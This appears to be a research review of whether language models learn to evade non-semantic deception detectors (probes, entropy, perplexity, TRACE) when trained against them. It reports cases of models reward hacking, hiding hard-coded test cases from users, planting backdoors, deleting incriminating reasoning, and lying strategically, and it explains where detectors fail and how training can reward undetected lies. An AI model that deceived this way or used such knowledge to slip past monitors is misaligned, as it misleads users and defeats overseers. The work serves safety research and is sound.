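# Do Language Models Learn to Evade Non-Semantic Deception Detectors When Trained Against Them?

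## What is a non-semantic deception detector, and what does training against one mean?

A deception detector is a program that scores responses from a language model, a system such as ChatGPT that produces text one short piece, or token, at a time. Some detectors also use a record of the model's internal computation. A high score means the response is probably misleading. Developers want such detectors because language models now do a lot of work that nobody checks line by line. Many of these models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A content-based monitor is a detector, usually a second language model, that reads this reasoning and judges its content.

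A non-semantic detector scores text without interpreting its meaning. It may count words, measure how predictable the text was, or test how much of the reasoning the answer needed. Activation probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, are often included in this category, though they fit it only partly.

Once a detector works, a developer may want to train against it by lowering the model's reward whenever the detector's score is high. The developer hopes this will remove the deception, but the model may keep deceiving while getting low scores. We need some definitions before asking whether non-semantic signals remain more reliable under this training than monitors that read the model's reasoning.

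### Deception, error and reward hacking

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so passing them requires cheating. In one of its illustrations, a user asks a coding agent (a language model that can write files and run programs) for a function that recognises prime numbers. One of the tests wrongly requires the function to return "not prime" for 7. The agent adds a line that returns "not prime" whenever the input is 7, every test passes, and the agent tells the user not to worry because the tests passed.

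The special case for 7 is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) defines it using two reward functions. The proxy $\hat R$ is the reward used in training (here, whether the tests pass), and the true reward $R$ is what the developer has in mind but often cannot compute (whether the function recognises primes). A hacking model does well on $\hat R$ and badly on $R$, whether or not it misleads anyone.

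The agent's report that "the tests passed" is true, but it deceives the user by omitting the special case, which leads them to believe that the function works. Deception does not require a false statement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the examples of a feint in sport and of leaving something out of a conversation. If the agent had written "I hard-coded 7 because one test looks wrong", it would still have hacked the test, but it would not have deceived anyone.

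Real agents can also cheat without misleading the user. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) collected 55 cases in which recent Claude models special-cased an impossible test. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case all 55 times. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. A detector trained on labels for cheating therefore learns a different target from one trained on labels for misleading the user, and the two kinds of label are easy to confuse. In a pilot with a smaller model, labels based only on the agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of success, although the agent had reported changing the test in all nine.

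Error also has to be ruled out. An agent that misunderstood the task could hand over the same broken function with the same cheerful report, and the Alignment Forum post *Misalignment classifiers* notes that a wrong answer by itself could be either deception or a mistake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) therefore define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe. They count only the poker player's kind as strategic deception, and they argue that researchers still lack examples of it in language models that anyone can label with confidence. To place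 the coding agent on this scale, we would have to know, for example, whether its report would change if the user were about to read the code.

That is hard to check in an experiment with thousands of responses. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves out intent and defines deception functionally, as a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, usually to the deceiver's benefit. Training experiments can use even narrower definitions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count a response as deceptive when the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. Training experiments need clear labels like these, but results on plain contradictions may not carry over to the poker player.

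### What each kind of detector looks at

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a content-based monitor as an automated system that reads the chain of thought, plus other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. If the coding agent's reasoning contains a line such as "the test wants False for 7, I'll just special-case it", the monitor can easily flag it. Models do write such things, sometimes as openly as "Let's hack". But the monitor has nothing to flag if the reasoning contains only a plausible discussion of divisors.

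A distributional signal is a statistic of the text or of the token probabilities. In *RogueAI* (2026), a classifier that used only word count, hedging words, question marks and ellipses picked out the deceptive one of two agents more often than human players did. Other signals use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens as it wrote. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, compute the average

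$$C = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the first token, the second and so on, each time in view of the prompt and whatever it had written up to then. For the coding agent, one would calculate this over the response and compare it with the usual value for honest work. The calculation needs no knowledge of primes. The hope behind it is that deceptive text involves less predictable word choices, which Asad and colleagues treat as something to explore, since the probability of a token is no direct measure of truth.

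Some detectors that use token probabilities are still semantic. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a baseline that prompts the model with the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracts the log-probability of the reply denying deception from that of the reply admitting it. The resulting score depends entirely on what the question and replies mean.

A structural signal measures how the model's reasoning is organised, or how much the answer depends on it. The clearest case is TRACE, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, which is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than doing the real task. Suppose the coding agent wrote 1,000 words of reasoning. TRACE cuts the text off after the first 100 words, makes the agent submit its code at that point, and records the reward. It repeats this at 200 words, 300 words, and so on, then plots expected reward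 against the share of the reasoning used. The score is the area under that curve. An agent that settled on the special case at once can pass the tests from the first cut onwards, so its area is larger than that of an agent that solves an ordinary task and needs most of its reasoning to pass. The length of the reasoning alone would not be a reliable score, because a hacking model can write a long justification for its shortcut.

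The last kind is the activation probe. While a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, for every token. The usual probe is a logistic regression on one such vector:

$$p(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on responses labelled honest or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave take $h$ from the middle layer at the last token. In the running example, the detector takes the vector at the end of the agent's report and computes one weighted sum.

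### Why probes and word counts are borderline

A probe's weighted sum doesn't include any text, so in one sense a probe ignores what the text says. But it may still detect meaning that the model represents internally and leaves out of its answer, which is what advocates of probes hope for. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, argue that a model that deceives strategically probably needs a consistent internal representation of the truth it is concealing and of the fact that it is deceiving. On this view, a good probe is semantic and has better access to what the model represents than a monitor that reads only the written reasoning.

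What a given probe detects has to be tested, though, and it can turn out to be something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing linear probes on datasets they built so that truth conflicts with some other property. Every probe failed at least one test. Many tracked how likely the response was, or whether it complied with an instruction, rather than whether it was true. A probe that tracks likelihood is in practice a distributional detector, while one that tracks compliance is still semantic but detects the wrong property.

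Word-frequency classifiers are also hard to label as semantic or non-semantic. The standard version, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the less common it is in other texts. A simple classifier then learns which weights are associated with deception. It ignores word order and grammar, but if it has learned to react to "hard-coded" and "workaround", it is a crude content-based monitor. Research on human lying has long mixed word statistics with semantics. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), for example, uses a program that counts words against psychological dictionaries and describes this as an analysis of both word usage and semantics. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a TF-IDF classifier came close to an activation probe at detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), especially in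 one of the two models, where the probe may have relied partly on surface features.

Detectors can be more or less non-semantic. Punctuation rates and average token probabilities are near the non-semantic end, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning is at the semantic end. Probes and word counts fall in between. Most of the direct evidence on training concerns probes, and results about probes are weak evidence about purely statistical signals.

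### Measuring accuracy

In a made-up example, a detector scores 1,000 reports from the coding agent, 100 of which are deceptive, and flags every report that scores above a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reports | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest reports | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of deceptive reports that the detector catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest reports that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at that rate, 45 of the 125 flags are false alarms, because honest reports are much more common than deceptive ones. Raising the threshold might reduce the flags to 50 deceptive and 9 honest reports, which would lower the false positive rate to 1% but miss half the deceptive reports.

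AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case $d$ scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one $h$, or $P(s(d) > s(h))$. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the detector ranks 81,000 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Ghosh found that a long run of failed tests does not distinguish cheating agents from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.517.

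A detector can have a high AUROC and still be weak. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. These detection rates matter more than AUROC when false alarms must be rare.

### Watching, selecting and training

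A developer can use the same detector in three ways. The mildest is monitoring, where the detector scores a finished model's responses and a person reviews the flagged ones. The second is selection, where the developer trains several models and discards those that fail the detector's check. The third is training a model on the detector's score itself.

Selecting models with a detector can have a very different effect from training against it, as a calculation in the Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates. Suppose only 10 of every 100 training recipes yield an aligned model (one that behaves as intended), and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a developer who keeps trying recipes until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the test is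 instead part of the training objective, and a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to pass it, nearly every model passes and the chance falls back to about 10%. The post describes this last figure as an intuition about how training would go, and it depends on the assumption that the test is easy to circumvent.

Training against a detector can mean a direct penalty. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $s(x,y)$ is the detector's score, the model now learns to maximise

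$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The detector can also act at one remove, through the labels that say which of two responses is better. Cundy and Gleave do it this way, and so do Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, who keep the detector out of the reinforcement learning stage on purpose. The labels in both studies rest on a value of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that it catches. The best-paid behaviour is still a lie, provided that it gets past the detector.

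Training against the detector could change the coding agent in three ways. It may become honest, and either stop special-casing the test or say that it did so. It may learn evasion, which means that the detector's score falls while the deceptive behaviour continues. In that case the agent still special-cases the test without reporting it, and only the wording, the token probabilities, the layout of the reasoning or the activations have changed. Or it may become a worse programmer, for instance because the training damaged internal representations that it needed for the work. The FAR.AI team expect such damage when training suppresses existing representations, and give it as one reason why probes should be hard to evade. Real training runs can produce a mix of these outcomes.

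The worry about evasion is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The industry is already wary of this with content-based monitors. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal.

The detector's score falls in all three outcomes, so a falling score doesn't show which one occurred. Researchers have to check the deception and the ability separately, without the detector. This is easy with the prime-number function, where they can look for the special case and then see whether the report mentions it. Cundy and Gleave had another language model judge the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

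In a fair comparison between kinds of signal, the detectors should also start with the same true positive rate at the same false positive rate, and the training pressure against them should be equally strong. Some deception has to survive training, because a fully honest model can't be used to test whether the detector still catches deception. It also helps to have a copy of the model that went through the same training without the penalty, since ordinary training can make a detector less accurate without any evasion. The comparison then shows which kind of signal keeps more of its accuracy after training.

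## How well do non-semantic signals detect deception before training pressure?

A fair comparison requires knowing how accurate each signal is on models that haven't been trained to evade it. Published accuracies range from chance to near perfect, but they are hard to compare because some researchers test detectors on lies, some on copied answers, and some on whether a model reasons silently.

### Signals from the structure of the reasoning

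Wang and colleagues built TRACE to catch reward hacking that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. In one of their set-ups, the number printed in front of a maths problem is also its correct answer. Problem 8 starts with 10 cells. Every hour two cells die and each of the others splits in two, and the question is how many hours pass before there are 1,540. Working through the problem gives 16 cells after one hour, then 28, then 52, and reaches 1,540 after 8 hours, but a model that has learned to copy the problem number has the answer before it writes any reasoning.

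Suppose TRACE cuts the reasoning at five points and forces five answers at each. The results in this table are made up:

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the problem number | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0.96 |
| Model works through the hours | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 0.36 |

Each fraction is the share of forced answers that earn the reward, and the average of these fractions approximates the area under the curve. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of the model before reinforcement learning, which they assume does not hack yet. If that threshold were 0.5, TRACE would flag the first response and pass the second.

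The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with loopholes of this sort. One of the 3-billion-parameter models solved 75.2% of the maths problems when given the right number, 19.6% when given no number and 1.3% when given a wrong one, so it was clearly copying. The researchers compared detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most of the hacks and most of its flags are correct. On these maths problems, TRACE scored between 0.88 and 0.96, while a content-based monitor, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, scored between 0.52 and 0.76. Both kinds of detector scored lower on code. When the prompt contained a full solution, TRACE scored 0.65 and 0.59 on two models, while a smaller monitor scored 0.16 and 0.05. These monitors date from 2024, and a current model might close some of the gap.

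In another set-up, the checker accepted any negative number. Models learned to derive an answer normally and then put a minus sign in front of it, which left almost nothing for a monitor to flag. TRACE still scored at least 0.87, because the forced early answers were already negative.

The main confounder is task difficulty, because TRACE works only if the loophole is easier than the task. An honest model that can answer a question with little reasoning also gets a high score. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and similar puzzles. A model that hacks before training begins would also raise the threshold. Because TRACE measures shortcut use rather than concealment, an agent that copies the answer and admits it should get the same score as one that hides it.

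TRACE also needs a reward to compute, which is often missing outside maths and code. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, remove this requirement by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. Let $c(t)$ be the share of forced answers that match the final one when the model has only the first $t$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens. The latency is then

$$\tau = \min\{\,t/T : c(t) \ge 0.8\,\}$$

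or, with five forced answers at each cut, the smallest share of the reasoning at which at least four of them match. The researchers ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 50 grade-school maths problems, once as written and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median latency fell from 0.727 to 0.032, and latency separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878. On the 40 problems that the model got right both times, the AUROC rose to 0.931, so the method wasn't simply detecting mistakes. Their original idea, that honest reasoning would show more backtracking, failed with an AUROC of 0.520.

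This experiment involves no deception, because the prompt openly offers the answer. The hint also stays in the prompt while the model gives its forced answers, so a model that ignored the hint and did the arithmetic could also look committed from the first cut. The result shows that the method can detect an answer in the prompt, but doesn't show that it can detect when the written reasoning is a sham. The method also missed the four hinted runs where the model got the answer wrong, because their latency looked like that of honest reasoning.

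In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) study behavior closer to real deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations where the model can gain by misleading someone: a bluffing card game, a maze whose guide earns money per instruction, commission-based investment advice, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. No prompt tells the model to deceive. A program labels deception using facts the other party lacks, for example by comparing the rival job offer a candidate claims with the one the candidate really has.

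The researchers then look for the sentence at which a model commits to deception. They keep the first $k$ sentences of its reasoning, sample 50 continuations, and record the share $\hat p(k)$ that end in deception. If adding one sentence raises this share by more than 0.3, say from 20% to 70%, they count that sentence as a deceptive commitment. A classifier must identify these sentences from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. Its inputs include how much attention stays within the current sentence and how sharply this changes from one sentence to the next.

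Merrill and Srivastava trained the classifier on four situations and tested it on the fifth. With all the attention features, AUROC was 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.71 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.73 and 0.64 for two smaller models. Raw activations did about as well, at 0.65 to 0.71. Word frequencies were barely better than chance, with a best AUROC of 0.544.

An AUROC of 0.7 is too low for a working monitor, but this test is harder than most because the deception is unprompted, the situation is new to the classifier and the prediction comes before the answer. There is also some causal evidence that attention matters here. Replacing the activity of a small set of attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) with activity from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in situations not used to choose the heads. However, the classifier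 summarises attention across all heads, so it may not be using the same signal.

The labeling treats any move off the shortest path as deception by the maze guide, so poor navigation is also labeled as lying. In addition, only 16% to 58% of deceptive responses, depending on the model, contain a clear commitment sentence. The rest have no single moment for this detector to find.

### Signals from the predictability of the text

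Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token. If it gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, use the average entropy of a response and its trend over the response. They add four other indicators, such as whether the answer survives a rewording of the question. They want to know whether a model reasons step by step when nobody asks it to.

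They gave two versions of Qwen3-4B the same questions under three prompts: one asked for steps, one forbade them, and a neutral one contained only the question. With $D$ as the distance between two sets of indicators, the score is

$$S = D(\text{neutral}, \text{no steps}) - D(\text{neutral}, \text{steps})$$

A positive score means the neutral response resembles step-by-step reasoning more than a direct answer. On 50 grade-school maths problems, the scores were +1.87 for the version tuned for reasoning and +1.41 for the other. Entropy contributed more than any other indicator.

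Response length confounds the score. Before correction, the score was significantly positive in five of eight control tests that needed no multi-step reasoning, such as "What is 8 × 6?". After Singh and colleagues removed the part of each indicator that length could explain, only one of the eight was still significantly positive, and only barely. The correction might also remove real signal, because reasoning can make a response longer. A second set of questions, with yes-or-no answers, didn't independently confirm the result.

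The neutral prompt also left the models free to write out their reasoning, and they often did, so much of the "hidden" reasoning may have been visible in the text. The experiment also included no lies. The study therefore doesn't show that entropy reveals reasoning missing from the text, or that such reasoning is deceptive. To use entropy as a deception detector, one would have to show both.

A small model's ability to predict a larger model's reasoning is a more direct approach to missing steps. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues took the idea from a proposal to penalise leaps of logic in training, but used it only for detection. If a model leaves out a step, a smaller model should find the next part of the text harder to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

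$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_t\right)$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the small model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve coding problems, in some cases while planting a backdoor, a secret input that makes the program give a wrong answer. Average perplexity, measured with QwQ-32B, was 20% higher for reasoning that discussed the backdoor than for honest reasoning, but the scores overlapped heavily. The more important test used reasoning from which Claude had deleted the passages about the backdoor, because a content-based monitor has little to flag there. On this test, perplexity was barely better than chance.

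A second version did much better than the purely distributional one, which failed on the case that matters most. The small model predicted the next sentence, and Claude judged whether the prediction matched the real one. This distinguished the edited reasoning from honest reasoning with an area under the curve of 0.925. But Claude was comparing meanings, so this version is partly a content-based monitor.

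Even the 0.925 may be optimistic. Cutting sentences out of a text leaves gaps, but a reader commenting on the work guessed that a model deliberately hiding part of its reasoning could also make the rest look logical. The team acknowledges that deletion is a crude substitute for hidden reasoning. They also warn that any small change in the prompt or the model's weights could shift average perplexity. This is a problem for a signal that developers might use during training, when the weights change constantly.

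### Activation probes and residual rank

Linear probes have the strongest reported results. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, and the other contained simple role-play. They tested the probes in more realistic cases, such as a trading agent that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes flagged text that was only about deception.

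In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published method. The code pooled individual token scores across all the ordinary chats instead of first averaging them within each response. Correcting this error lowered the true positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2% but did not change the AUROC figures.

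Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies work on models trained to lie habitually. They trained 13 such models from the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when it translates the user's words into French, but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The belief appears in its chain of thought, so the researchers know that the denial is a lie.

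Besides the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the study tested two detectors that ask follow-up questions. Did-You-Lie asks the model whether it just lied and applies a probe to the activations at its reply. The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and classifies the pattern of token probabilities in the replies, so it is close to a distributional signal. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest responses correctly passed, and guessing gives 0.5.

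| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors lost much of their accuracy, even though nobody had trained these models to evade a detector. Part of the loss comes from poorly placed thresholds. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranks a lie above an honest response three times out of four, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separates the two well.

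To test whether the fine-tuning or the kind of lie made detection harder, the researchers gave a model without the fine-tuning a prompt to keep the same secret about the user's gender. Did-You-Lie worked well on the prompted model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the fine-tuning seems to have weakened it. The other two detectors were already near chance on the prompted model, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie at all.

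GPT-5.5 Pro, used as a content-based monitor that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours this monitor because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Confounders in the training data are a further problem for probes. von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer followed the normal prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt, the AUROC of a Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of Did-You-Lie fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

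The score of the probe modelled on Cundy and Gleave's lie detector barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, but the probe failed another test. The model had to answer questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, (13), with a wrong answer in the right ones, [11]. Its AUROC was 0.032, so it nearly always rated the wrong answer as more honest.

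Better training data helped a great deal. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the model obeys an instruction to answer falsely. Their own probe then scored 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt, and 1.000 on three tests for specific confounders. The perfect scores are unsurprising because they had designed the training data around those confounders, and there are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

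*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors tested on *Liars' Bench*, an earlier collection of lies, often failed on types of lie that were new to them, particularly when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone. Access to a model's internals ought to be most useful in those cases.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes an internal signal that needs no labelled examples. The idea is that a model that knows the truth and states something else should have more competing structure in its activations. At each layer, one stacks the activation vectors for all the tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share that remains outside the eight largest:

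$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \dots}$$

In a smaller example that sets aside only the largest singular value, values of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a residual rank of 0.1, while 6, 3 and 1 give 0.4. Nyoma averages the score over all layers and guesses that the higher-scoring of two responses is the lie.

Nyoma used role-play to get three small chat models to give false answers to questions they could answer correctly. The guess was right for all 18 pairs of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 40 from a 7-billion-parameter one and all 34 from Phi-3-mini. To check that the score wasn't just detecting wrong answers, Nyoma also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. One copy of each version gave correct answers except after a trigger, and another always gave wrong ones. For the same wrong answers, the residual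 rank was more than twice as high in the copy with the trigger.

The perfect scores depend on having a pair of responses, exactly one of which is a lie. Without pairs, the score can fail to distinguish lying from uncertainty. On the smallest chat model, honest mistakes averaged 0.208 and correct answers 0.176. The problem was smaller on the 7-billion-parameter model, where lies averaged 0.279 and honest mistakes 0.227, and it disappeared on Phi-3-mini.

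Text length also affects residual rank. A text of eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of exactly zero, because its matrix has at most eight singular values, and the prompts that elicited lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length on the smallest chat model, their average score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, but the guess was still right for all 20 pairs. That is reassuring, though the test covered only one small model and 20 geography questions. Instructing a model to make its lie sound natural didn't lower the score, but Nyoma leaves open whether training could.

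### How the signals compare with a monitor that reads the reasoning

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, makes a broader comparison on nine tasks where a monitor reading the chain of thought does poorly. They used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, as the monitor and compared it with three kinds of probe and a word-frequency classifier. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best version of the monitor.

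Only two of the tasks are close to deception. In one, the detector must decide whether a model really agrees with the user or is being sycophantic, and in the other, whether the model worked out its answer or copied a hint. Even in these two tasks, the labels mark a hidden influence on the answer, whether or not the model tried to mislead.

The other seven have little to do with deception. Three are about what a model will do next: whether it is about to stop reasoning, whether repeated criticism will lead it to use a command to delete itself, and how it will answer another question. Two are about whether an answer, or the amount of reasoning behind it, is unusual for that model. One is about the model's confidence partway through, and the last is about choosing sentences for a summary.

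The probes and word-frequency classifiers had their largest leads over the GPT-5.2 monitor on stopping and self-deletion. On the stopping task, GPT-5.2 predicted that the reasoning was about to end in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt and the data, when the true figure was 50%. The trained classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from about 46,000 labelled examples, while the monitor got a handful at most. The test set had only 58 items. The result supports the claim that reasoning contains signals a monitor can miss, but it provides little evidence about whether probes or word counts are better than a monitor at catching lies.

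### When word cues stop working

Evidence from human writing gives more reason for caution about surface cues. Psychologists have proposed that liars write less, use simpler sentences, mention fewer sensory details and avoid the word "I", partly because lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested such cues on arguments that participants wrote for a given statement. Participants also reported what they believed. To separate lying from being wrong, the study counted an argument as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth would be deceptive if they argued that the Earth goes round the Sun.

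The cues had almost no correlation with deception in any of the three collections, two in German and one in English. In older datasets, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but these cues differed between datasets. Classifiers that had done well on the older data performed near chance on the three collections. Velutharambath and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to quirks in how researchers collected the texts.

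Content-based methods did no better. Instruction-tuned language models also performed near chance and tended to treat factual correctness as a sign of honesty. The failure is therefore not specific to non-semantic signals. A short text may contain too little evidence of what its writer believes.

The writers were humans with little at stake, so the findings may not carry over to language models. The findings do fit the result from Merrill and Srivastava, whose word-frequency classifiers failed when the situation changed. They may also explain why a few surface features did so well in *RogueAI*, where all the text came from a single game. The psychological theory fits poorly with TRACE, which associates cheating with less effort than honest work. Unusually low effort can't be a general sign of deception, because keeping up a false story is hard even though taking a shortcut can be easy.

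### What baseline accuracy predicts about training

If a signal scores honest and deceptive responses about equally, penalizing it during training gives a model little incentive to become more honest, and the model may only change its style. Current evidence suggests that this applies to perplexity when the incriminating passages are removed from the reasoning, and to word frequencies in unfamiliar situations.

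High accuracy is harder to interpret, because researchers measure it on the lies a model already tells. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each lie, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 lies is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With the corrected catch rate of 73.2%, ten lies raise that chance to 96%. Real lies are not independent, and a detector might miss none of the lies a particular model can produce. But reinforcement learning samples a very large number of responses and makes the rewarded ones more common, so a small set of missed lies can matter far more during training than in the test.

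The confounders may be a better guide than accuracy to how a model could evade a detector. A model could lower its score by avoiding the topic of deception if a probe reacts to that topic, or by changing the length of its output if the score depends on length. Wang and colleagues expect that a penalty based on TRACE would lead models to keep hacking but produce responses that earn the reward only once the full reasoning is in place. They did not test this. Cooney and colleagues, whose detectors lost so much accuracy without training pressure, call training models directly against detectors an important next step.

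## When does a penalty from a lie detector teach honesty, and when evasion?

Reinforcement learning gives each response a language model writes a reward, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Honest answers and lies that the detector misses both avoid the detector's penalty, and the details of the training set-up determine which of the two increases faster.

### How the penalty reaches the model

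Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. With a detector score $s$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the expected reward is the sum over all possible responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,[R(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)]$. Suppose that the detector is fixed and scores only the text. Then the weights affect this sum only through the probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

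$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more likely. The bracket before it is a single number that sets how far to move, and whether to move forwards or backwards. Training samples responses, scores them and reweights them. The derivative of $s$ doesn't appear, so training never calculates how a small change to the response would change the detector's score.

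Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, and *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) lists REINFORCE as another name for it. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that the reward doesn't have to be continuous. A developer could therefore penalise a distributional or structural signal that has no usable derivative, such as a word count, the length of a response or the TRACE score, which requires rerunning the model on pieces of its own reasoning.

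The algorithm in most of the experiments below is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Here is a made-up group of eight, with the reward values that Cundy and Gleave use:

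| Response | Number in group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Lie, caught | 3 | −1 | −1.375 |
| Lie, missed | 1 | 2 | +1.625 |

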